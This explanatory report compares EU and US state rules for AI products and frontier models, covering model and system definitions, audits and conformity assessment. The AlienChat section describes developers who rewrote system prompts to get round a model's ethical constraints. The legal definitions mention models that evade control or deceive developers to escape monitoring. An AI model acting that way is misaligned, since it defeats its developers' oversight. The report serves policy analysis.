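# Rules for AI products and rules for frontier models: why they differ, and who audits what and when

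## What separates a rule for AI products from a rule for frontier models?

Governments regulate artificial intelligence with two kinds of rules. Product rules apply to AI software based on its purpose and where a company sells it. For example, a program that helps diagnose patients comes under medical-device law, and one that ranks job applicants comes under employment law. Frontier-model rules apply to the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and to the companies that train them, regardless of how the models are later used. The European Union put both kinds into one statute, the AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025). In the United States, the two kinds are mostly in different statutes,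 often at different levels of government.

### Models, systems and the companies behind them

A model is the result of training. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and an architecture, which specifies how a computer combines those numbers with an input to produce an output. Before a nurse or a recruiter can use a model, somebody has to add a screen to type into, standing instructions (the system prompt), filters that block certain requests or answers, and perhaps a connection to patient records. The model plus these additions is an AI system. A product is an AI system, or a machine with one inside it, that a company offers for some use.

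EU law distinguishes AI models from AI systems for the sake of legal certainty, according to *Recital 97*, one of the explanatory passages that precede the AI Act's articles (artificialintelligenceact.eu). *Article 3* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment (European Commission). *Recital 100* describes a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be integrated into many different downstream systems (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The European Commission advises that AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, usually count as systems because they contain a model and have some form of interface.

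The company that trains a model is its developer. The EU term "provider" is wider, covering anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name, whether paid or free, according to the Act's text as reproduced by Digital Policy Alert. A deployer, such as a hospital or an employer, uses an AI system in its own work. A downstream company builds a product on a model that another company trained. The Act's similar term, "downstream provider", also includes firms that build on their own models, according to a glossary from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, trains its GPT models and sells ChatGPT, so it is a developer and, in EU terms, the provider of both the models and the system.

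### Two products on one model

Suppose that two products run on the same frontier model. Both send text to it over the internet and get text back.

One product is a triage assistant for emergency departments. A small company makes it and sells it to hospitals in Germany and Illinois. A nurse enters the patient's complaint, vital signs and a few notes, and the assistant suggests how urgently a doctor should see the patient. The other product is a CV-screening tool that employers use in New York City. It scores each application against the job advertisement and ranks the applications by score for the recruiter.

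Before release, the model's developer can check whether the model gives sound medical answers in general, whether it rates otherwise identical CVs differently depending on the applicant's name, and whether it would help someone make a pathogen. But the developer cannot test a product that does not exist yet. If a hospital later uses the model in a triage assistant, the developer does not know which patients the hospital sees, how its nurses abbreviate their notes, or whether they treat the assistant's suggestion as a second opinion or let it reorder the queue. It also does not learn whether a patient the assistant ranked as non-urgent got worse in the waiting room.

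The developer of a model used in a CV-screening tool doesn't know the job, the pool of applicants or the score below which recruiters don't look at an application. The developer therefore cannot work out what share of women and of men clear that score. These selection rates depend on the tool, the employer and the applicants, so testing the model alone cannot measure them.

The developer could learn some of this if it had access. A developer that runs the model on its own servers handles every request, and could read the triage company's instructions if contracts and privacy law allowed it. It still would not see what happens in the ward or the job interview. Downstream companies lack information too. The triage company cannot tell what went into the training data, what the developer's tests for weapons-related knowledge found, or how well the developer guards the weights against theft.

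### Five points of difference

| | Product-level rule | Frontier-model rule |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | Intended use, sector and place of sale | The model's scale or capability, or the developer's size |
| Which harm it targets | Injury, unfair treatment or loss among the people the product affects | Very large harm, such as mass casualties |
| Who bears it | The product's maker, and often the deployer | The developer |
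| Who checks | The maker itself, an outside body or a sector regulator | Mostly the developer itself, under a public authority |
| When | Before sale or first use, then during use | Around a model's release, then as the model or its risks change |

Much of the difference between the two kinds of rules follows from what triggers them. Product rules depend on the product's intended purpose. In EU law, that purpose depends heavily on what the provider says in the instructions for use, sales materials and technical documentation, as listed in the definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Two companies could sell nearly identical software, one as a general chatbot and the other as a triage assistant, and have very different duties. Frontier-model rules usually apply based on the computing power used to train the model, which doesn't change with how a company describes its product.

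The harms differ in scale and in how they can be detected. A product can be checked by its effects on the people it is for. A wrong triage score, for example, injures one patient, and a hospital can compare scores with outcomes. US state frontier laws deal with catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or very large damage. Because this risk has to be assessed before the harm occurs, frontier checks rely on tests of what a model could do and on the developer's precautions.

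Conformity assessments, audits and inspections are different checks, though people use the terms loosely. A conformity assessment is the procedure by which a maker shows, before sale, that a product meets its legal requirements. The maker often does this alone, but for some products an independent organisation (in the EU, a notified body) must take part. In an audit, an independent party examines non-public evidence and judges it against a stated standard or claim. In an inspection, a public authority can use legal powers to demand documents or enter premises without the company's consent. A developer that tests its own model and publishes the results has done none of these, however good the tests are.

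In the EU, the two sets of duties also start at different times. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. According to the European Parliament timeline, the duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and in August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A CV-screening tool on sale in Germany today may therefore run on a model whose developer already has duties under the Act, while the high-risk duties for the tool itself have not begun.

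### Where does the model end?

Dividing duties this way assumes that one can tell the model from the system. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) looked for an agreed line between the two and found none. They searched three academic databases for papers since 2012 in which a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. They screened 896 papers and kept 37. They also manually reviewed more than 80 official, standards and policy documents, with the EU, the United States and China as the main jurisdictions. Across both searches they counted 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, and 43 for models. The academic search covered only English-language work and yielded few papers, so the evidence comes mostly from the official documents.

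They found that most of the official definitions go back to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which had adapted them from a standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In the OECD's 2019 text, a model was a representation of the world outside the system. The 2022 text merged that idea with the logic that turns inputs into outputs, and by 2024 the OECD was using the word in five different senses within one document. The OECD also stated that its definition of an AI system deliberately left liability aside. EU legislators then aligned their own definition of a system with the OECD's and based legal duties on the distinction between models and systems.

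The definitions that Sun and colleagues propose for today's neural networks are narrow. A model is "trained parameters and their architecture". A system is one or more models, an interface that takes inputs from an environment and delivers outputs to it, and the configuration that connects these with any other components. To place a given part, one checks whether it is a component of the system and whether it consists of trained parameters. If both hold, it belongs to the model. (Architecture gets in separately, because parameters cannot compute anything without it.)

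Fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen examples, counts as changing the model because it changes the weights. Low-rank adaptation, a method that needs less computing power, freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Sun and colleagues count the adapter as part of the model too, because it holds trained parameters and has no use by itself. So if the triage company trains an adapter on old hospital cases, it has altered the model. The definition doesn't settle whether the company has made a new model and so taken on a developer's duties.

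A system prompt contains no parameters, so it falls outside the model. The triage company might add an instruction telling the model to choose the more urgent category whenever it is in doubt. This would change only the system, yet it could easily matter more to patients than the adapter does. The distinction between model and system is clear in this case, but it does not depend on how much a change alters the product's behaviour.

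Safety filters are harder to classify. A list of banned words is plainly part of the system, but many filters are themselves small trained networks, and for those the two-part test gives "yes in some cases". In their later discussion of EU law, Sun and colleagues treat output filters and guardrails as system components, without making an exception for trained ones. The two passages could be reconciled by another of their rules, under which trained parts form a single model only if they work together on one inference and can't be used separately. A filter that sorts text into safe and unsafe works by itself, so it would be a second model inside the system rather than part of the frontier model.

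Developers ship filters and models as one package and have never settled what to call it. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and switched to "system card" with GPT-4; Anthropic made the same switch with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro describes safety filtering at the product level. Sun and colleagues point out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists input and output filtering among the suitable safeguards, so a rule for frontier models already covers components that fall outside their definition of the model. If the developer tested the whole package and the triage company then runs the model with different filters, the test results may no longer hold.

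### The AlienChat case

A criminal case in Shanghai depended on the same boundary. In 2023, two developers built AlienChat, a companion chatbot, on a foreign large language model. It had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of them paying, when police detained the developers in April 2024, according to *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (South China Morning Post, 2026). In a random sample of 12,495 chats from 150 paying users, 3,618 (about 29%) contained obscene material. In September 2025, the Xuhui District People's Court convicted both men of producing obscene material for profit. One received four years in prison and the other eighteen months.

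The defence lawyer Zhou Xiaoyang told the South China Morning Post that foreign models of that time were prone to produce pornographic replies, and that the client had edited the system prompt only to make the chatbot smarter and better at meeting users' emotional needs. But Zhou also quoted the prompt, which instructed the model to expect explicit sexual content. The court found that the developers had written and modified system prompts to get round the model's ethical constraints. They had also promoted the app with rankings of popular characters and rewards for their creators, as the Yangtze Evening Post, 扬子晚报 (2026), reported from the judgment in *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变*.

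Sun and colleagues, who wrote before the appeal ended, reach the trial court's conclusion through their own reasoning. They argue that the developers changed the system but not the model, and that the system's behaviour changed. That seems right, but the definition only establishes that the prompt is part of the system, not how much of the output it caused. Running the same conversations with and without the prompt could help measure that. Zhou said that an experiment could test the link and that the defence had applied for one, according to *大量用户跟AI聊天内容“涉黄”，App开发者、运营者被判刑；二审判决：罪名有调整，刑期不变*, a report on the news portal NetEase, 网易 (2026). The appeal court instead heard an expert of its own choosing in May 2026, mainly on whether large models had evident defects.

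On December 3, 2026, the Shanghai First Intermediate People's Court upheld both sentences but changed the offence from "producing" to "producing and disseminating" obscene material, according to a defendant's family, cited by 刘 (2026) in the Beijing News article *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*. Press accounts don't give the court's reasons, so the finding about the prompts rests on the trial judgment. A court in Yuyao has since used similar reasoning to hold the builders of another app responsible because they had substantive control over its output, according to the Legal Daily article *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (法治日报, 2026).

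## What do frontier-model rules require, and who checks?

As of December 2026, developers of frontier models have binding duties in the European Union and California. Duties in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. All four jurisdictions set a threshold of computing power and leave most of the testing to the developer. Their rules differ more in what outsiders can see and how authorities can respond.

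### Systemic risk under the AI Act

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, for instance after an alert from its panel of independent scientists, and it can change the threshold. Under Article 52, the provider, normally the developer, must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or it becomes clear that it will. A provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides.

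Under Articles 53 and 54, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. It must also give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses. These providers must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware against intruders.

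These rules don't specify how much testing is enough. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the Code to show compliance, while those that don't sign have to satisfy the AI Office some other way. Most of the large Western developers signed, though Meta refused and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter.

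That chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory decides in advance which levels of risk it will accept and sets them out in a framework. It must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Around the time it releases a model, it sends the AI Office a report with its test results and its reasons for going ahead. It only has to publish summaries of both documents, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

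The Code also requires independent outside evaluators to test the model, in addition to the developer's own testing. A developer may do without them if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a suitable reference model, or if the developer searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. To qualify, an evaluator needs expertise in the particular risk, experience in testing models, adequate information security and an agreement to keep commercial secrets. Few organisations have all of that for biological weapons, for example, so the exception for a failed search could matter a good deal. A developer that uses this exception has to count the missing test as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Outside evaluators test the model but don't judge whether the company has kept to the Act or to its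 own framework.

The AI Office makes that judgement, and its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code. The Commission can then require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

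### Three state laws from one template

The first state frontier-model law was the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but objected that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". On March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that align the act with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois became the third state with such a law on July 6, 2026. The amended New York text (the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*) and the Illinois General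 Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* share most of California's definitions word for word.

In all three states, a frontier model is a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) by the developer. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

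The definition of catastrophic risk combines a scale of harm with a type of conduct. The risk has to be a foreseeable and material one that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
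- carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere doesn't count, and neither does a fall in a company's share price.

A large developer must publish a framework for managing these risks and comply with it. The framework describes, among other things, how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it handles risks from using its models internally. Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, covering basics such as intended uses and restrictions on use. In their reports, large developers also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments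 and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another schedule they set, large developers also send the state a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use.

SB 53 leaves the quality of the framework almost entirely to the company. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), described the bill as a "very light-touch approach" without particular standards for the disclosures. A developer could set a high threshold for what counts as dangerous, publish it, and comply.

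| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| Revenue test for full duties | None | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million |
| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days under the Code, by type of harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
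| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation |
| Required outside check | Evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | None | None | Annual audit |
| Start | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |

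New York and Illinois set much shorter deadlines than California, but all three laws define a reportable incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring also counts, even if nobody is injured, provided the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The EU Code, by contrast, gives a signatory five days to report a serious security breach such as the theft of weights, whether or not anyone gets hurt. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

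Only the state attorney general can sue for the main penalties, and in each of the three acts the clause that sets them covers only large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but that clause sets no fine for failing to do so. For the largest companies, a million dollars is small next to the cost of training a frontier model. The damage a lawsuit could do to their reputation may deter them more, though no one has yet had much chance to see whether it does.

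The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if that "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also set penalties of up to $10 million, and up to $30 million for later violations. The amendments dropped both the ban and penalties of that size. Under these three statutes, a developer may release a model that its own tests found dangerous, provided that its framework allows the release and it reports the results honestly. The requirements could become stricter over time, because New York's new office can write rules, including further reporting duties, and California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers.

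### Which laws would an invented model trigger?

Suppose that a developer trains a model with 300 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A common estimate of the operations involved is 6 × parameters × tokens. To process one token, the computer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Here the estimate is

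6 × (3 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25.

This is more than seven times the EU threshold, so the developer must notify the Commission, and it could have known before training began that it would have to. The model is still below the states' threshold of 10^26.

The developer then spends another 3 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning to improve the model's coding. The total is now 1.02 × 10^26, and the developer has a frontier model in California and, from January 2027, in New York and Illinois. The margin is only 2%, well within the error of the estimate, so a real company this close to the line would have to count operations from its own training records. (For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula needs the number in use rather than the total.)

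The company's revenue was $300 million last year, so it must give the three states the basic transparency report and incident reports, but not a framework. If its revenue in 2027 reaches $600 million, it becomes a large developer on January 1, 2028. In Illinois, the audit duty applies 90 days later, at the end of March. The EU's duties don't depend on revenue.

### How the audit duty disappeared and came back

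Illinois's audit requirement began as a New York proposal. As introduced on March 27, 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have required large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. The auditor would have seen unredacted materials, and the attorney general could have read the unredacted report. The clause was gone by June 9, and the New York State Senate passed the bill without it on June 12, according to the dates in PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*. The audit was therefore removed before Hochul's amendments, which cut much else from the bill.

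Similarly, California legislators amended SB 53 in July 2025 to require annual audits, but removed the requirement by September. The audits would have started only in 2030, to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. The committee listed the removal first among the changes legislators had made to address opponents' concerns.

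Illinois then enacted a clause that closely follows New York's first draft, down to the 90-day grace period and the lead auditor's signature. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two most obvious candidates for an audit, both supported the bill, the Daily Herald reported. Their support suggests they didn't consider the requirement unworkable, or at least preferred it to what else they expected from the states. The audits start in 2028, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that this leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. California's legislators had thought auditors needed more than four years.

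The other two states, New York and California, have returned to the question of outside checks. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), which RAISE's sponsor Andrew Gounardes introduced in May 2026, would require an annual outside check of whether a developer follows its framework. From 2029, only state-accredited verifiers could do these checks. The bill was referred to committee the day it was introduced, and FastDemocracy's *S 10373* lists no later action. California's governor signed two laws on September 9, 2026. One, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), deals with organisations that would independently verify AI systems and models. The other creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. A news item on the California State Senate website describes the system as voluntary, so no developer in California has to hire a verifier or auditor.

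### What the Illinois auditor examines

The auditor checks whether the company complies with one section of the act. That section requires the company to publish and follow a framework, issue transparency reports, and send summaries of internal-use risk to the state. It also bars misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The rules on incident reports and whistleblowers are in other sections, so the audit does not formally cover them. The auditor would still come across incidents indirectly, because the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to them.

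Because the developer writes its own framework, the audit mainly compares what the developer did with what it promised. For example, if a developer commits to repeating its biological-weapons tests whenever it substantially modifies a model, the auditor can check the dates of the modifications against the dates of the tests. It is harder to judge whether the tests were any good, and the act doesn't clearly require the auditor to do so. The audit report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and assess internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority.

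The act entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law. It doesn't mention a right to run tests on the model. An auditor could argue that some claims are impossible to verify without testing the model, but a developer could reply that a model isn't a "material". The company may also impose security rules, such as letting the auditor read documents only on its premises and limiting notes and copies. Such limits make sense for documents about weapons tests or the protection of weights, but they make it harder for the auditor to recheck something after leaving.

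The Illinois General Assembly barred the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other and barred any payment that depends on the audit's result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier-model safety. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and no state body accredits auditors. An auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient, and the ban on result-based payment does little to remove it. The pending New York bill would let the state respond by revoking a verifier's accreditation or temporarily barring its staff from taking jobs with developers.

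Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the emergency management agency. It may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit. Both authorities can request access to the report, but the developer may make the same redactions. New York's first draft was stronger because it gave the attorney general the full text on request. The Illinois act does exempt any unredacted report the authorities hold from public-records requests, so legislators evidently thought the state might sometimes obtain one.

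The first audit results may take a while, because the act requires a developer to "annually retain" an auditor from January 1, 2028, but sets no deadline for finishing the audit. The Illinois duty to have a framework starts the same day, so an auditor who begins early in 2028 will have little conduct under Illinois law to review. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal standard instead of its own, but only if that standard includes an equivalent independent audit.

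### The federal "voluntary framework"

There is no comparable federal statute. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that, according to the Brennan Center (2026), targets the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced models. The order calls for a "voluntary framework" under which developers give the government access to such models up to 30 days before release. Just Security notes that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance.

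Within days, the government showed that it could restrict frontier models without a licensing law. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. The Brennan Center called the measure a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners' use of Claude Fable 5, the only one of the two that was publicly available. Lee (2026) points out in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that it was unclear at first whether the government had singled out Anthropic. Then, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, initially to a small set of American companies.

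*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. The argument for this view is that a developer that has watched a competitor lose its best products overnight because of the government's conduct is unlikely to treat a request from that government as optional. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) likewise describes the framework as voluntary "in name only".

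Just Security objects that the order cites no statute authorising compulsory permits, and that courts would quickly block an attempt to require them. That is probably right about the law, but a court can only block a requirement that a developer challenges. A company that wants to sell its next model within weeks, and perhaps win government contracts too, has good reasons not to sue. "Licensing" therefore seems a fair word for the pressure on these two releases, though it doesn't fit perfectly, because an ordinary licence has published criteria and usually a way to appeal. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, so outsiders can't tell what the government tests for or which result would hold up a release.

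### Patients and job applicants

Suppose the triage assistant and the CV-screening tool both run on a model that all these laws cover. The assistant regularly ranks older patients with sepsis as less urgent than they are, and over a year 60 of them die in hospitals across Illinois. This is not a catastrophic risk under the state definition, because the deaths, though more than 50, didn't happen in a single incident, and giving a bad urgency score isn't one of the model behaviors the definition lists. The developer therefore has no duty under the act to test for it or report it, and the auditor has no reason to ask about it. The CV-screening tool is even further outside the definition, because rejecting qualified women at twice the rate of men causes no deaths or property damage.

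The transparency report comes closest to helping, because it must include the model's intended uses and any general restrictions. If the developer advises against use in emergency medicine, the triage company and its hospital customers can read that warning, but they won't learn how accurate the model is for patients over 80.

The EU's concept of systemic risk is wider and includes serious effects on public health and fundamental rights that can spread at scale. A model that marks down women's CVs for thousands of employers arguably poses such a risk, but discrimination isn't among the four risks that signatories to the Code must always assess. The state acts leave all duties under other laws in place, and those laws govern the accuracy of a triage score or the fairness of a shortlist.

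## What must a high-risk AI product show before it is sold in the EU?

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems cover the accuracy of a triage score and the fairness of a shortlist. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that the system meets seven sets of requirements, on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. For most of the purposes the Act lists, including recruitment and credit scoring, the provider does this without an outside assessor.

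These duties have not started yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation 2026/1744, postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for AI used for listed purposes, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Two routes into the category

The first route is through Annex I, a list of EU product-safety laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product. The AI Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A of the annex, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. For products in Section B, such as cars, trains and aircraft, most of the Act does not apply directly, and the EU has to write matching requirements into each sector's own law.

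The second route is through Annex III, which lists purposes in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The CV-screening tool falls under employment. The triage assistant falls under essential services, which include systems for triaging emergency patients. It is probably also a medical device, which would make it high-risk under Annex I as well. Under the 2026 amendment, a provider whose system is covered by both annexes follows the assessment procedure of the product law. The amendment is less clear about which starting date applies, so a cautious company would prepare for the earlier one.

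Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude that a system with an Annex III purpose is not high-risk after all. The system must pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, and must do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past human decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result;
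- prepare for an assessment that somebody else will make.

A system that profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics, never qualifies for the exemption. This excludes the CV-screening tool, because it scores each applicant. A program that only converts CVs into a common layout could qualify.

The provider itself judges whether its system is exempt. It must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database before sale. The European Commission had proposed dropping the registration, but Parliament and the Council kept it, according to the law firm Cooley. They shortened the entry, so the provider no longer has to summarise its reasons there. The entry still shows which of the four conditions for exemption the provider relies on, and national authorities can ask for the full assessment.

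### The evidence for Articles 9 to 15

The amended AI Act requires the following evidence (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

| Article | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life | A record of foreseeable risks and misuse, the measures against them, and test results |
| 10 | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data | Records of the data's origin and preparation, known gaps, and checks for bias |
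| 11 | Keep technical documentation | A file, complete before sale and kept up to date, that demonstrates compliance |
| 12 | Log events automatically | Logs that let someone trace what the system did and spot new risks |
| 13 | Inform deployers | Instructions that give the purpose, accuracy, limits and known risks |
| 14 | Allow human oversight | Features and procedures that let a person understand, override or stop the system |
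| 15 | Be accurate, robust and secure | Declared accuracy figures, and tests against errors and attacks |

None of these articles sets a minimum accuracy. The provider has to choose its metrics and thresholds before testing, and they must be "appropriate to the intended purpose". The company behind the CV-screening tool might require its ranking to match that of experienced recruiters in nine cases out of ten, and women and men with similar careers to reach the shortlist at similar rates. Another company could choose eight out of ten. Article 9 also requires that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable". With no outside assessor, the provider makes that judgement itself.

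A provider's position resembles that of a frontier developer that writes its own safety framework, but the AI Act fixes the subjects the provider must cover, including the people and places where the product will be used. Under Article 10, data sets must take account of the geographical, behavioural or functional setting of use, as far as the product's purpose requires. A triage assistant tested only on notes from American hospitals would therefore be hard to defend in Germany. Article 13 requires the instructions to give, "when appropriate", the system's performance for specific groups, so a hospital could learn how well the assistant works for patients over 80.

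Checking for bias requires data that companies often don't have. Testing whether the CV-screening tool disadvantages people of a certain ethnic origin means knowing the applicants' ethnic origin, and EU data-protection law normally restricts the use of such information. The Act lets providers of high-risk systems use it if they can't check for bias effectively with other data, including synthetic data. They have to restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. The 2026 amendment extends this permission to deployers and to providers of other systems and models, but doesn't oblige them to check for bias. An employer could now test the tool on its own applicants.

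Human oversight may be the hardest requirement to prove. Under Article 14, the design must help people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. A provider can easily show that the screen has an override button, but it is harder to show that a tired nurse would press it. The provider could test this by inserting wrong scores into a simulated shift and counting how many the nurses correct, but Article 14 doesn't prescribe such a test.

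### Who carries out the conformity assessment?

The Act has three procedures, and the choice depends on how the system came to be high-risk.

Under internal control, the provider does everything itself:

1. It checks that its quality management system, the written procedures for design, testing, data and incidents, meets Article 17.
2. It examines the technical documentation and decides whether the system meets Articles 9 to 15.
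3. It checks that the actual development process and the plan for monitoring the product after sale match the documentation.
4. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for compliance, and adds the CE marking.

The provider keeps the declaration and the documentation for ten years and must hand them over if an authority asks. The European Commission's *Article 43* explains that internal control is the compulsory procedure for seven of the eight areas in Annex III. A company can therefore sell a CV-screening tool, a credit-scoring system or an exam-marking system that no one outside the company has examined. The Commission may extend outside assessment to these areas later, taking into account how well internal control works and whether there are enough assessors.

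Biometric systems are the exception. Their providers may choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, which are European technical standards written to match the law's requirements, or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise, a notified body authorised by a member state must assess the system. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority does this instead.

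A notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, then monitors the quality system, according to the European Commission's *Annex VII*. It can see the training and test data if necessary. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must run suitable tests itself. It can also demand access to the trained model and its parameters, but only after other reasonable ways of checking have failed. Illinois law gives the auditor of a frontier developer no explicit right to run tests.

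Companies choose and pay the notified bodies that examine them, a weakness shared with the Illinois audits, but the EU has more ways to counter it. The member state can suspend or withdraw a body's authorisation, and the Commission can investigate its competence. Certificates last at most four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I systems, and the notified body can withdraw a certificate earlier if the system stops meeting the requirements.

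For products covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I, the provider follows the procedure in the product's own law, such as the one for medical devices, and the assessment also covers Articles 9 to 15. The provider can combine everything in one technical file and one declaration. Some product laws let a provider avoid the notified body by following harmonised standards, and the 2026 amendment confirms that adding high-risk AI doesn't remove this option. But the provider must then also follow standards or equivalent Commission specifications for all the AI requirements, so the option is of little use until those exist.

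The amendment also made one check stricter. The earlier text of Article 43 gave notified bodies for these products the powers to see data and run tests. The new text adds the AI Act's rules on examining and monitoring the quality management system.

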